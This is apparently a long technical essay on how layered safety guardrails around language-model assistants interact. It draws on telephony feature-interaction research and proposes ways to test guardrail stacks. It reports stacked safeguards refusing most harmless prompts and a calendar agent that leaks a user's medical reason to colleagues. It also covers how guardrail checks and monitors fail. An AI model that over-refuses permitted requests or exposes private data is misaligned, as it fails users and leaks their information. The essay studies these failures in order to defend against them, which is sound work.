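| Harmless requests received | 9,900 | 9,801 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 99 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 48% | 8% |

The classifier still catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its alarms are mostly wrong because the filter has removed most of the harmful requests and left nearly all the harmless ones. If π is the share of harmful requests among those it receives, the share of correct alarms is

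π(1 − m) ÷ (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

and the filter has reduced π from 1% to about 0.1%.

The classifier still works, but it now raises about 11 false alarms for each correct one, compared with 1.1 before. An engineer who looked only at the alarms might conclude that it had broken. Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on how bad a miss would be. Guaranteeing that half of all alarms will be correct is a poor choice for a guardrail in a stack, because a colleague can break the guarantee by installing a good filter elsewhere.

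The catch rate can also change if the filter and the classifier tend to miss the same requests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where positive dependence between two tests makes the second less sensitive among people the first test cleared. At a correlation of 0.5, the classifier would catch an average of only 4.5 of the 10 harmful requests that got past the filter, although it catches 90% of harmful requests when used alone.

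The model also filters requests by refusing some of them. Karne found that classifiers caught harmful requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often when the model refused them as when it answered them. In the most extreme case, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. A catch rate that covers both groups therefore overstates how much the guardrail adds to the model's own refusals.

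### When a combined rate counts as an interaction

A stack's error rates almost always differ from those of its parts, so an engineer needs some expected result to compare them with. A statistical interaction is a departure from a stated baseline. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, explain the two common baselines, one based on adding effects and the other on multiplying them. Let p₀₀ be the rate of some outcome with neither factor present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the rates with one factor, and p₁₁ the rate with both. There is no interaction on the additive scale if

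p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 0

and none on the multiplicative scale if

(p₁₁ × p₀₀) ÷ (p₁₀ × p₀₁) = 1

In a simple example, all harmful requests pass when there are no guardrails, and 10% pass with either of two guardrails alone. If the guardrails are independent, the second passes a tenth of the requests that the first let through, so 1% get past both. The multiplicative measure is then 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 1, which correctly indicates no interaction. The additive measure is 0.01 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.81, which wrongly indicates a large interaction. Its baseline subtracts 90 percentage points for each guardrail, which would leave −80% of the requests. The two baselines nearly agree when the effects are small. If each guardrail passes 99% of harmless requests, the multiplicative baseline predicts that 98.01% will pass both, and the additive baseline predicts 98%.

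VanderWeele and Knol show that an interaction in real data can be positive on one scale and negative on the other. In one study, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither risk factor, 0.67% with asbestos exposure, 0.95% for smokers and 4.50% for smokers exposed to asbestos. The combined risk is 2.99 percentage points higher than the additive baseline but only 0.78 times the multiplicative one. If both factors have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the scales. So the claim that two guardrails interact statistically is almost uninformative unless it specifies the scale.

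The multiplicative baseline is sensible for pass rates because it is what independence predicts, but a departure from it doesn't prove that one guardrail changed what another did. The two Claude judges missed 4.7 times as many actions together as independence predicts, even though neither judge's verdict affected the other's. In telephony, a feature interaction requires some behaviour to change when the other component is present.

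Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found changes of that kind. They put seven safeguards around an older open model, Vicuna-7B, and sent it 100 harmless prompts. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. With all seven together, 83 were refused, including 23 that had not been refused under any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards change the model's input. One adds instructions that encourage refusal, and the other sends the model several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to combining safeguards. The formulas for F cannot predict this because they assume that each guardrail's verdict on a request stays the same when others are added.

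With all seven safeguards stacked, 83% of the prompts are refused, compared with about 68% expected if the safeguards acted independently. The 68% estimate counts the 8 prompts that Vicuna refuses without any safeguard only once, and assumes that each safeguard's total includes the same eight. Multiplying the seven separate pass rates without this correction counts those refusals seven times and predicts 81% refusals, which would hide the effect of stacking.

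### An input filter with selective output review

The effect of a second check is easier to follow when the guardrails don't alter any text. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a stack in which the same model, Jev, judges both requests and answers by giving a probability that each is harmful. They used Jev to guard a small Qwen model on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones from a test of excessive refusal.

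In the simpler arrangement, the orchestration code blocks any request that scores 0.5 or more. In the other, it blocks requests that score 0.9 or more and passes those below 0.3 without further checks. For requests in between, the model writes an answer, Jev scores the answer alone, without the request, and the code blocks it if it scores 0.5 or more. Doctors use a similar rule when they order a second test only if the first result is unclear.

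| | No guardrail | Input filter only | Input filter with selective output review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked at input | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| Harmless prompts refused by the model | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless prompts blocked at output | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Harmless prompts answered | 247 | 223 | 240 |
| Harmful-labelled prompts answered, out of 720 | 527 | 17 | 40 |

The arrangements stopped 3, 27 and 10 of the 250 harmless prompts. The program that detects refusals found three, but one was actually an answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. A person also checked 40 answers labelled harmful from the arrangement without guardrails and found that 6 were safe.

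The selective arrangement stopped 17 fewer harmless prompts than the input filter alone, mostly because it used a higher threshold for blocking at input. With the same input thresholds and no output review, the stack would have stopped only 4 harmless prompts and answered 47 harmful-labelled ones. The review prevented 7 answers to harmful-labelled prompts and added 6 false blocks. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so the input filter alone blocked it, while the selective arrangement let the answer through. A question about staging a massacre for a TV show scored 0.41, low enough for the input filter alone to pass it, but its answer scored 0.64 and the review blocked it.

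The output check received answers to only 43 of the harmless prompts, and it blocked 6 of those answers (14%). This is not its false-block rate on harmless answers in general, because the input filter had sent it the requests that were hardest to judge.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also compared the arrangements at equal numbers of false blocks. With its threshold raised to 0.765, the input filter alone stopped 10 harmless prompts, as many as the original selective arrangement. It let the model answer 4.6% of the harmful-labelled prompts, while the selective arrangement let it answer 5.6%. Retuning all three thresholds of the selective arrangement lowered its figure to 3.9%, but they chose those thresholds on the same prompts they used for the comparison. They then chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% false blocks, and tested them on the rest. The best selective setting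 used no output review, and both arrangements stopped 14.0% of the new harmless prompts.

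## Where does the comparison with telephony fail?

A telephone engineer can usually look up in the feature's specification what call forwarding should do with a particular call. Developers have no such specification for how an input filter should handle every message about poisons. They train the filter on examples because they can't write the rule down. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares the problems of combining machine-learning models to feature interaction, and argues that the missing specification is their root cause.

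They contrast such systems with a program that prepares tax returns. One component computes the taxpayer's income, another the deductions, and a third writes the form. Each output is right or wrong for the input its component received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies in the income component. If every component is right, so is the return. Correcting one component may expose an error that was already present in another.

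### A correction that made a caption worse

The main example in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) is a program that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words for what it recognises in the picture and gives each word a score. A language model, much simpler than current ones, turns the words into 500 likely sentences without access to the picture. A ranker then compares the sentences with the picture and picks one.

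The program captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photograph contained no blender. The detector had listed one, but with a score of only 0.57. The language model had used the word in an odd sentence that ranked 108th of the 500, and the ranker chose that sentence despite the low-scoring word. Any of the three components could have prevented the mistake, and none broke a written rule, so it is hard to attribute the mistake to one of them.

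Another photograph showed a teddy bear, glasses and a keyboard. The detector also listed a computer, and the caption put the bear on top of a computer. Nushi and colleagues removed the computer from the list and raised the scores of the remaining words to 1. The new caption was worse because it described a person wearing the glasses and holding the bear, and there was no person in the picture. They attribute this to the language model, which they say rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and added someone to wear them.

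They also used 1,000 photographs to measure the effect of corrections. Crowd workers corrected the components' outputs, the program used the corrected outputs to finish the captions, and workers judged the results.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
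| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Most corrections helped, so the teddy bear is an exception. Correcting the activities seems to have lowered the figures slightly, but the differences of 7 and 11 photographs could easily be chance. The corrected activities were of little use because the language model often produced nonsense from them, such as "A woman holding an office". Improving the ranker helped more than improving the detector, although the program's designers had expected the detector to be the best component to improve.

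This is what Kästner and colleagues mean when they write that accuracy "does not compose nicely". Suppose the ranker picks the best available sentence for 90% of photographs in tests that use the current detector and language model. A better detector leads to different sentences, so the 90% may no longer hold. The error rates that a guardrail's supplier promises have the same weakness, since they depend on which requests reach the guardrail.

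Blame is just as hard to assign in the example stack. The redactor removed six-year-old Emma's age, and the output classifier then passed an adult dose of aspirin for her. The classifier had no age to go on, but a cautious doctor might say that no answer about aspirin should go out unless the patient's age is known.

A correction could also do harm in the guardrail stack. Suppose the redactor is meant to remove ages but misses those written as words. A parent who writes "my six-year-old" gets a warning not to give aspirin. An engineer then makes the redactor more accurate, so it removes the age from the next parent's message, and that parent gets the adult dose. Both stories about the stack are invented, but the second has the same fault as the teddy bear case, because in both a later component worked better with the earlier one's mistake.

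### Feature interaction among language-model agents

Kästner and colleagues wrote about image captions and self-driving cars. Kästner and Kang later applied the idea to language models with Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. Their example is an agent that can list calendar events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, revealing the reason. Each tool worked properly, and the leak came from using them together.

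*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), cites the telephone literature and uses a test that closely follows its definition of an interaction. They studied agents that update their own memory, instructions, skills and tools. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe in the first three runs, could still do its task with each update alone, and became unsafe with both. This happened in 22 of 157 eligible pairs on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third.

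Zhang and colleagues also looked for failures that needed three updates, and found 15 in 138 eligible groups on one benchmark and 3 in 578 on another. In all 18 cases, every smaller combination was safe when tested, but a language model can behave differently from one run to the next. The proof that checking pairs is enough does not cover these cases, because a language model isn't a set of explicit rules. The study tested components of an agent, not guardrails, so its rates don't carry over to guardrail stacks.

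### The model reacts to its guardrails

A telephone feature can change the number a caller dials, but the network then connects the new number like any other. A language model responds to the whole text, so if a redactor replaces one word, the model may give a different answer, refuse, or ask a question. The output guardrails would then check a response that nobody saw when testing the redactor.

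The effect of adding a component can also depend on the model it is added to. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on questions that require several facts, and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. Adding a step in which the agent reviews its own work lowered the score of a small Llama model with tools from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the score of a larger Llama from 0.369 to 0.441. These figures come from one run of 100 questions per combination, but Liu repeated the small model's test ten times and the score dropped again, from 0.233 to 0.193.

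Liu calls such losses interference, though much of it may not be interaction in the telephone sense. A formula that added up each component's separate effect predicted the small model's scores better than one that also included terms for pairs of components. Planning, for example, tended to make the agent worse whichever other components it had. The losses also nearly disappeared with the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and today's best models are far stronger. It is unclear whether conflicts between guardrails fade in the same way, because a more capable model doesn't stop an input filter from blocking a request before the model receives it.

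Classifiers also react to wording and context in ways that telephone features don't. Call screening always gives the same result for the same number, but a classifier may pass one wording of a question and block another. She et al. found that even one harmless, irrelevant document could change a guardrail's verdict. People also reword requests that a guardrail has blocked, so its verdicts influence what it receives next.

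When a telephone company changed its software, an engineer could see which lines had changed, but retraining a classifier to fix one mistake can alter its verdict on any request. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, define a regression as an update overturning a previously correct decision. They note that if a guardrail uses a language model, checking for regressions means rerunning old examples, which is expensive and may not give the same result twice. Some newer guardrails read a written policy along with each request, so a company can change what they block without retraining them. According to *SafePyramid* (2026), how well guardrails carry out such policies is still largely unexplored.

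### What a decidability proof rules out

Could a company avoid these problems by checking every possible answer? Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a limit on what any guardrail can do. In their model, a policy is a set B of forbidden outputs. A guardrail is any program that reads a request and an output and always returns "pass" or "block". It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A set is decidable if some program can always determine whether a given string belongs to it. Their main theorem applies to a language model that can produce every finite string:

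an exact guardrail for B exists if and only if B is decidable

A program that decides B can serve as the guardrail. Conversely, an engineer with an exact guardrail can decide B. To find out whether a string w is forbidden, she tries every combination of request and random seed until the model produces w, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every string. She then runs the guardrail on w and the request that led to it, and the verdict shows whether w is forbidden.

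If B is undecidable, every guardrail misclassifies infinitely many outputs. If it misclassified only finitely many, the engineer could list them as exceptions and have an exact guardrail. A guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. Stacking guardrails doesn't help, because the guardrails and their orchestration code together are still a program that returns "pass" or "block".

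Some policies are decidable, such as a list of banned phrases. A ban on exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, and so is a ban on programs that would take some harmful action when run. The ban on programs is a version of Turing's halting problem, which is undecidable because no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Amer and colleagues use the halting problem again to show that nobody can write a general program for checking guardrails. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, even if it also blocks permitted ones. For any program e, one can build a guardrail that passes an output if e stops within as many steps as the output has characters, and blocks it otherwise. If e never stops, the guardrail blocks everything and is sound. If e stops, the guardrail passes every output above a certain length. When infinitely many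 outputs are forbidden, some of them exceed that length, so the guardrail isn't sound. A program that could determine which guardrails are sound could therefore determine which programs stop, and no program can do that. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular guardrail is sound, such as one that blocks everything.

The theorem's assumptions limit how it applies to real assistants. Real assistants have a maximum answer length, so the number of possible answers is finite. An exact guardrail therefore exists in principle, if only as an enormous table of verdicts, but for an undecidable policy no single procedure could produce the right table for every maximum length. The theorem also requires B to be a definite set, and "dangerous medical advice" isn't one until somebody says exactly which answers it includes. Amer and colleagues prove a result about messages that lead their reader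 to a harmful action, but it assumes a reader who carries out instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say that it is not a theorem about persuasion.

They also don't set a minimum for how often a guardrail must err in practice. For any fixed distribution of outputs, a guardrail that passes only a long enough finite list of permitted outputs will block everything forbidden and almost never block a permitted output. But an attacker doesn't choose requests at the usual frequencies. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $50 per request, however accurate the guardrail is on ordinary traffic.

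For a real guardrail stack, the size of the search is a more immediate obstacle than undecidability. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible requests of 100 characters, even using only lower-case letters and spaces. The number of possible telephone calls is also vast, but a telephone feature treats most of them alike, so an engineer could describe the feature with a few states and have a program explore them all. A classifier's verdict can depend on any word in the message, and nobody has a similarly small description that reliably predicts its verdicts. Even with such a description, someone would still have to decide which verdicts were right.

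### How clear were telephone requirements?

Kästner and colleagues think the problems they see in machine learning are "not fundamentally new", though machine learning may make them worse. They point out that most software specifications are informal text, cover only part of a program's behaviour, or don't exist at all.

Clear specifications don't prevent feature interactions. WordPress, a program for running websites, lets people install plugins that change a blog post before readers see it. One plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiling-face plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, and the weather plugin no longer recognises the tag. Each plugin does exactly what its author specified, and neither author could have written a better specification without thinking about every other plugin that someone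 might install.

Some telephony requirements were vague too. Experts in the 1998 contest disagreed about what Teen Line was supposed to do, and new features made old statements about calls false. A fair comparison should therefore not assume that telephone switches had complete and undisputed requirements.

Developers could also specify more than they do now. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents. Of these, 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining it. The paper then examined three benchmarks that do state checkable rules, such as a ban on cancelling a flight that has already taken place. Ordinary program code could enforce 74% of their requirements, and simple checks were enough for 95% of those. These benchmarks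 cover agents with narrow jobs, so the share that code could enforce would probably be much lower for requirements like "no dangerous medical advice".

The reply is convincing about vague requirements, but less so about requirements people have agreed on. If the contest committee had decided that Teen Line must prevent all charges during homework hours, an engineer could have programmed that rule into the switch, and it would have applied to every call. Now suppose the health company's doctors agree that the assistant should answer a certain message about overdoses. Developers can add that exact message to a list of exceptions, but they can't list every way of phrasing it. They can also retrain the classifier with the message as an example, but that doesn't guarantee that it will allow other phrasings or that its other classifications will stay the same. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge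 this difference, writing that even if everyone agreed on the correct output for each input, nobody would expect a model to get every one right.

### What an engineer can still prove

Considered apart from other guardrails, the output classifier is supposed to keep dangerous medical advice from reaching the user. This requires the classifier to reject dangerous drafts and the orchestration code to withhold the drafts it rejects. Only an error rate can describe how reliably the classifier rejects dangerous drafts. The orchestration code is an ordinary program, so methods from telephony can still prove that it withholds rejected drafts.

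An engineer testing the orchestration code can treat verdicts as events, like a busy signal, without asking whether they are right. The example stack has three guardrails that can block. If each can pass, block or fail to respond, there are 27 combinations of outcomes, and a program can check what the code does in every one. The model's output varies, but *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how to replace the model with fixed responses so that each test gives the same result. However, a test that replaces all the components in this way reveals little about how the real ones work together.

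Proofs are also possible for guardrails that consist of explicit rules. Nguyen and colleagues describe each action by an agent as a record with fixed fields, such as the type of data and who receives it. A rule r has a condition and a decision dᵣ, which is either "allow" or "refuse". Its scope is the set of possible records that meet the condition. Two rules r and s conflict if

dᵣ ≠ dₛ and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(s) ≠ ∅

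Two rules conflict if they make opposite decisions about at least one possible record. Suppose the health company has one rule to refuse messages about overdoses and another to allow messages from people in distress. A program can find the conflict before anyone sends a message, because a single record can have both properties. This is very close to how telephone researchers search for two features that respond differently to the same event.

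The proof covers only what happens after the record is filled in. Nguyen and colleagues use a language model to fill in the fields that depend on ordinary text, and they state that their guarantees begin after this step. If the model fails to recognise distress in a message, the system can still refuse a person who needs help, even if its rules don't conflict. Doshi and colleagues' method has a similar limit. They had a program search every sequence of their calendar agent's actions up to a certain length, and with their safeguards in place it found no way for private data to leak. But the search assumed that each calendar event already had the right privacy label. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes the same point about toolkits for stacking guardrails, whose guarantees depend on how reliable each check is.

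The telephone engineers' habit of writing down assumptions is useful even when a guardrail can't be proved correct. Many conflicts in telephony arose because one feature broke an assumption behind another, and Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, measured a similar effect in a guardrail stack. Their system retrieves documents before the model answers, and a final check uses those documents to decide whether to release the answer. Withholding the documents from the otherwise unchanged check reduced its accuracy from 96.0% to 69.5%. An engineer can't prove that such a check will judge the next answer correctly, but she can write down that it needs the documents and prove that the orchestration code always delivers them.

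## How can a guardrail stack be tested for conflicts before release?

A test plan for the health assistant needs both proof and measurement, because an engineer can prove properties of the orchestration code but can only measure how well a classifier performs. Some of the steps below follow published practice, and the others are proposals that adapt methods from telephony to guardrails.

| Step | Basis |
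|---|---|
| Turn each stand-alone promise into a test that the full stack must also pass | Proposal, from the telephone definition of an interaction |
| Screen the ten pairs of guardrails for things they share | Proposal, from telephone filtering |
| Check the orchestration code for every combination of verdicts | Ordinary software practice; its use on a whole guardrail stack is a proposal |
| Record all verdicts on the same conversations and calculate what other configurations would do | Partly published practice |
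| Run the assembled stack wherever a guardrail changes the text or the model's behaviour | Published practice |
| Compare configurations with guardrails switched on and off | Published for complete sets of configurations; the smaller designs are a proposal |

### Promises as tests

Telephone researchers looked for features that met their requirements alone but not together. The health company can do the same by running each guardrail's test twice, once with only that guardrail on and once with all five. Because guardrails make errors, each test needs an acceptable error rate and a description of the kind of conversation it applies to.

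| Guardrail | Test to pass alone and in the full stack |
|---|---|
| Personal-data redactor | None of 3,000 invented names and birth dates in the test requests reaches the model |
| Input filter | It misses at most 10% of requests for help with poisoning or self-harm and falsely blocks at most 1% of acceptable ones |
| Output classifier | At most 5% of answers that are dangerous for the person who asked reach the user |
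| Source check | At most 5% of answers with an unsupported medical claim reach the user |
| Monitor with human review | A reviewer reads at least 90% of the staged dangerous conversations within a day |

The wording of the monitor's test matters because a test that required only a high score would still pass when another guardrail had filled the reviewers' queue. The people who label answers for the output classifier's test need to see the original message. If they see only the redacted request, they will label the adult dose of aspirin acceptable, because they won't know that Emma is six.

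The company also needs to test requirements that no single guardrail covers. For example, a distressed user should receive a supportive answer with a crisis line number, and someone who asks an ordinary question about ibuprofen should get an answer. In the 1998 telephone contest, du Bousquet's team missed interactions because it had written no property about when a call ends. The health company could similarly miss the blocked supportive answer, since all five guardrails can pass their own tests even when that answer is blocked.

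### Screening the ten pairs

Five guardrails form ten pairs. For each pair, an engineer asks whether the two guardrails share text, a signal, a resource or a policy.

| Pair | What they share |
|---|---|
| Redactor and input filter | Text: the filter reads the redacted request |
| Redactor and output classifier | Text: the model drafts its answer without the removed details |
| Redactor and source check | Text: a leaflet may support the draft but not for this patient |
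| Redactor and monitor | Text: the conversation record may contain placeholders |
| Input filter and output classifier | Policy: both have rules about self-harm |
| Input filter and source check | Nothing |
| Input filter and monitor | Signal: a block may keep a request out of the monitor's records |
| Output classifier and source check | Signal: either can reject a draft and cause the model to write another |
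| Output classifier and monitor | Signal: the monitor may receive the refusal without the blocked draft |
| Source check and monitor | Resource: both may send work to the same reviewers |

Screening rules out only one of the ten pairs. Kolberg and Magill's telephone filter discarded over 90% of call configurations, but nearly all the guardrails on one assistant handle the same conversation, so screening a small stack saves little testing. It is still worth an hour because it shows which kind of test each pair needs. Guardrails that share text need to be tested by running the real components together, while an engineer can check most shared signals in the orchestration code. For a shared resource, the company can send its reviewers a simulated week of alarms. For a shared policy, people need to agree on what should happen to a message that falls under both rules.

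Some evidence on how well such questions predict real conflicts comes from defences for other machine-learning models. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, studied how a defence against one risk can change a model's exposure to another. They traced many of these side effects to overfitting and memorization, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. From this, they predicted two unexplored interactions and confirmed both in experiments. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for measuring such side effects, treats them separately from conflicts between two defences.

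*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents a flowchart called Def\Con, meant to predict conflicts between defences. The first step is to check whether both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training). If they do, the next step is to check whether the later one changes the whole model or dataset, in which case it would override the earlier one. If they act at different stages, the next step is to check whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one protects against.

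An owner can watermark a model by training it to respond in a particular way to a secret pattern, which makes it possible to identify stolen copies. Attackers use the same technique, called a backdoor, so a later defence that removes backdoors will tend to remove the owner's watermark too.

Def\Con's flowchart correctly predicted whether two defences would conflict for seven of eight pairs from earlier research and 27 of 30 new pairs. Only eight of the new pairs conflicted, so predicting "no conflict" every time would have been right for 22 of the 30. The flowchart found five of the eight conflicts and raised no false alarms. A simpler rule, which predicts a conflict only when both defences act at the same stage, found none of the eight and raised six false alarms.

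One of the missed conflicts involved a model trained to withstand deliberately altered images. A later defence pruned the model, removing some of its parameters to get rid of backdoors. Accuracy on altered photographs of faces fell from 37% to zero. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the two defences depended on the same parameters, but the flowchart has no question about that. They also tried other settings for the defences in all three missed conflicts, which resolved one.

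These experiments used image classifiers, and the researchers left language models to future work. The flowchart would also need new questions for guardrails. It is designed to find a later defence that undoes an earlier one, whereas the redactor acts first and removes information that later guardrails need. The health company should treat the results of its own screening as a list of possible conflicts, and should still run the full-stack test for pairs that look harmless.

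### All 243 combinations of verdicts

To check the orchestration code, an engineer replaces each guardrail with a stand-in that returns whatever result the test specifies. The three blocking guardrails have three possible outcomes each, which gives 27 combinations. The redactor can change the text, leave it alone or fail, and the monitor can raise an alarm, raise none or fail. The five guardrails together therefore have 3⁵, or 243, combinations, and a program can try every one.

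Suppose the company's rule is that an answer may reach the user only if the redactor worked and all three blocking guardrails passed. The monitor acts later, so its outcome makes no difference. The rule allows an answer in 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 6 of the 243 combinations. Suppose also that the code treats a guardrail that fails to respond as if it had found nothing wrong, as one of OpenAI's libraries does by default. The code then releases an answer in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations, and the program lists the 66 that break the rule.

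The engineer should keep test cases in which one guardrail's verdict makes another's irrelevant, because they confirm that the code ignores the irrelevant verdict. For instance, when the input filter blocks a request, there is no draft for the output classifier to evaluate.

Retries add combinations to check. If the code lets the model write up to three drafts, the output classifier and the source check can each return three verdicts. With the other three guardrails, that makes nine verdicts and at most 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations, which a program can still check. The engineer can look for cases where the two guardrails alternately reject drafts until the attempts run out, and check that the user then gets something better than an error. If answers stream to the user, the program also has to vary the order of events, since a piece of text may arrive before or after the verdict on it.

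### Recording verdicts and recalculating

To measure how often the real guardrails stop acceptable questions, which the code check can't show, the company runs a fixed set of test conversations with blocking turned off and records every guardrail's score on each one. A program can then calculate what other configurations would have done. For example, a request that the input filter scored at 0.55 would pass at a threshold of 0.70 and be stopped at 0.40, so the filter doesn't need to be run again.

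Five guardrails that can each be on or off give 32 configurations. In the example stack, only the redactor changes the model's input, so two runs, one with the redactor and one without, can supply most of what the company needs to test all 32.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's counts of where each prompt stopped allow the same kind of calculation, because their guardrail only passed or blocked text.

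Recalculation stops working when one guardrail's action changes another's input. If the code asks for a new draft after a rejection, the model writes text that wasn't in the first run. If an earlier block would have cut a conversation short, the monitor has to score it again. Adding retrieved documents to what a guardrail reads can also change its verdicts, as She and colleagues found, so the recorded scores go out of date. A fixed collection of conversations can't show how real users would reword a blocked request.

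A refusal rate calculated from separate tests of each safeguard can be badly wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their full stack refused 23 harmless prompts that no single safeguard had refused. On 400 harmless prompts from another benchmark, the separate tests implied a refusal rate of 90%, but the full stack refused 398 (99.5%).

The health company can use the same comparison as its main test for statistical conflicts. For each conversation, it calculates whether the stack should stop it, runs the assembled stack, and examines any difference between the two results. The calculation already accounts for guardrails that overlap or whose errors add up, so a difference suggests that one component has changed what another does, or that the results vary from run to run.

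Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that putting the same seven safeguards in a different order creates a different system. If the company moves the redactor to after the input filter, it has to retest the assembled stack.

### Thirty-two configurations, sixteen or six

If more of the guardrails changed text, the company could no longer calculate the results for most of the 32 configurations from two runs. It would have to run each configuration it wanted results for, and it might look for a smaller set of configurations to test.

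Earlier studies have run every combination of the parts they tested. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) tested 48 combinations of system prompts and classifier settings. For each, it reported the success rate of malware requests and jailbreaks, the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, and the time taken. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five agent components.

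Statisticians call this a full factorial design. They also use fractional designs, which leave out some combinations. Software testers use covering arrays, which are even smaller.

| | Full factorial | Half fraction | Covering array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 32 | 16 | 6 |
| What it gives | The effect of every guardrail and every group of guardrails | The effect of every guardrail and every pair, if larger groups have negligible effects of their own | At least one run of every pair in each of its four on/off settings |
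| Main weakness | The most configurations to set up | It can confuse an effect of two guardrails with an effect of three | It cannot estimate the separate effects of all ten pairs |

For the half fraction, the company can choose the configurations in which an odd number of guardrails are on. Five have one guardrail on, ten have three, and one has all five, so this choice conveniently includes every stand-alone test and the full stack. The 16 results are just enough to estimate an average, five effects of single guardrails and ten effects of pairs.

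The tests leave no spare data to check the assumption about larger groups. For example, the estimate for the redactor and the input filter also includes any three-way effect of the output classifier, the source check and the monitor. If that three-way effect is sizeable, the company could wrongly blame the redactor and the input filter, or could miss a real conflict between them because the two effects cancel out.

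A covering array for five guardrails can be as small as this:

| Run | Guardrails switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | All five |
| 2 | Redactor, monitor |
| 3 | Redactor, input filter |
| 4 | Input filter, output classifier |
| 5 | Output classifier, source check |
| 6 | Source check, monitor |

The redactor and the input filter, for example, are both on in runs 1 and 3, only the redactor is on in run 2, only the filter is on in run 4, and both are off in runs 5 and 6. Every other pair also goes through all four combinations, in different runs. But six results can't separate ten pair effects, let alone the effects of the individual guardrails. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that deep-learning test methods based on covering arrays have aimed at coverage and have not modelled how interactions affect the system's behaviour.

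Six runs are enough to catch failures that are obvious when they happen, such as an error message when someone combines streaming with an output guardrail, or a secrets check that stops running because an administrator changed another check's settings. So few runs are unlikely to reveal that false blocks have risen from 2% to 3%.

Covering arrays become much more useful when there are many settings. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. There are 10²⁰ possible combinations, but one tool covers every pair of values in 180 tests. The health company could add settings for streaming, retries, the user's language and the cloud platform, and still have a short list of runs.

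The guarantee covers only the settings that the testers listed. If the health company's list has no entry for the patient's age, its array may never include a child. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, makes the same point about how testers divide a test into factors. It also judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes, partly because earlier research on neural networks found that higher coverage did not always improve defect detection.

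### How many parts does a failure need?

The half fraction is reliable only if groups of three or more guardrails have little effect beyond that of the single guardrails and pairs within them. Most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes an "interaction rule" in which one or two conditions cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures require three or more.

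Kuhn and colleagues collected the studies behind this rule and added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. In one of the studies, on medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the 109 faults analysed. Three faults needed more than two conditions to trigger them, and the most complicated needed four. The study had to leave out another 233 recalls because their records didn't contain enough detail. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, over 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

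Pairwise testing worked less well on some systems. When NASA tested planning software for a spacecraft, tests covering all pairs of input values found over 80% of two kinds of planning flaw but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interface. NIST therefore recommends testing combinations of four to six conditions when a system needs strong assurance.

These figures are only a rough guide for guardrails. Kuhn and colleagues assume that each input has few possible values, or that testers can group values that behave alike. They also assume that failures don't depend on complicated sequences of events. But a guardrail takes free text as input, where changing one word can change the verdict, and the behavior of a stack with retries depends on sequences of events.

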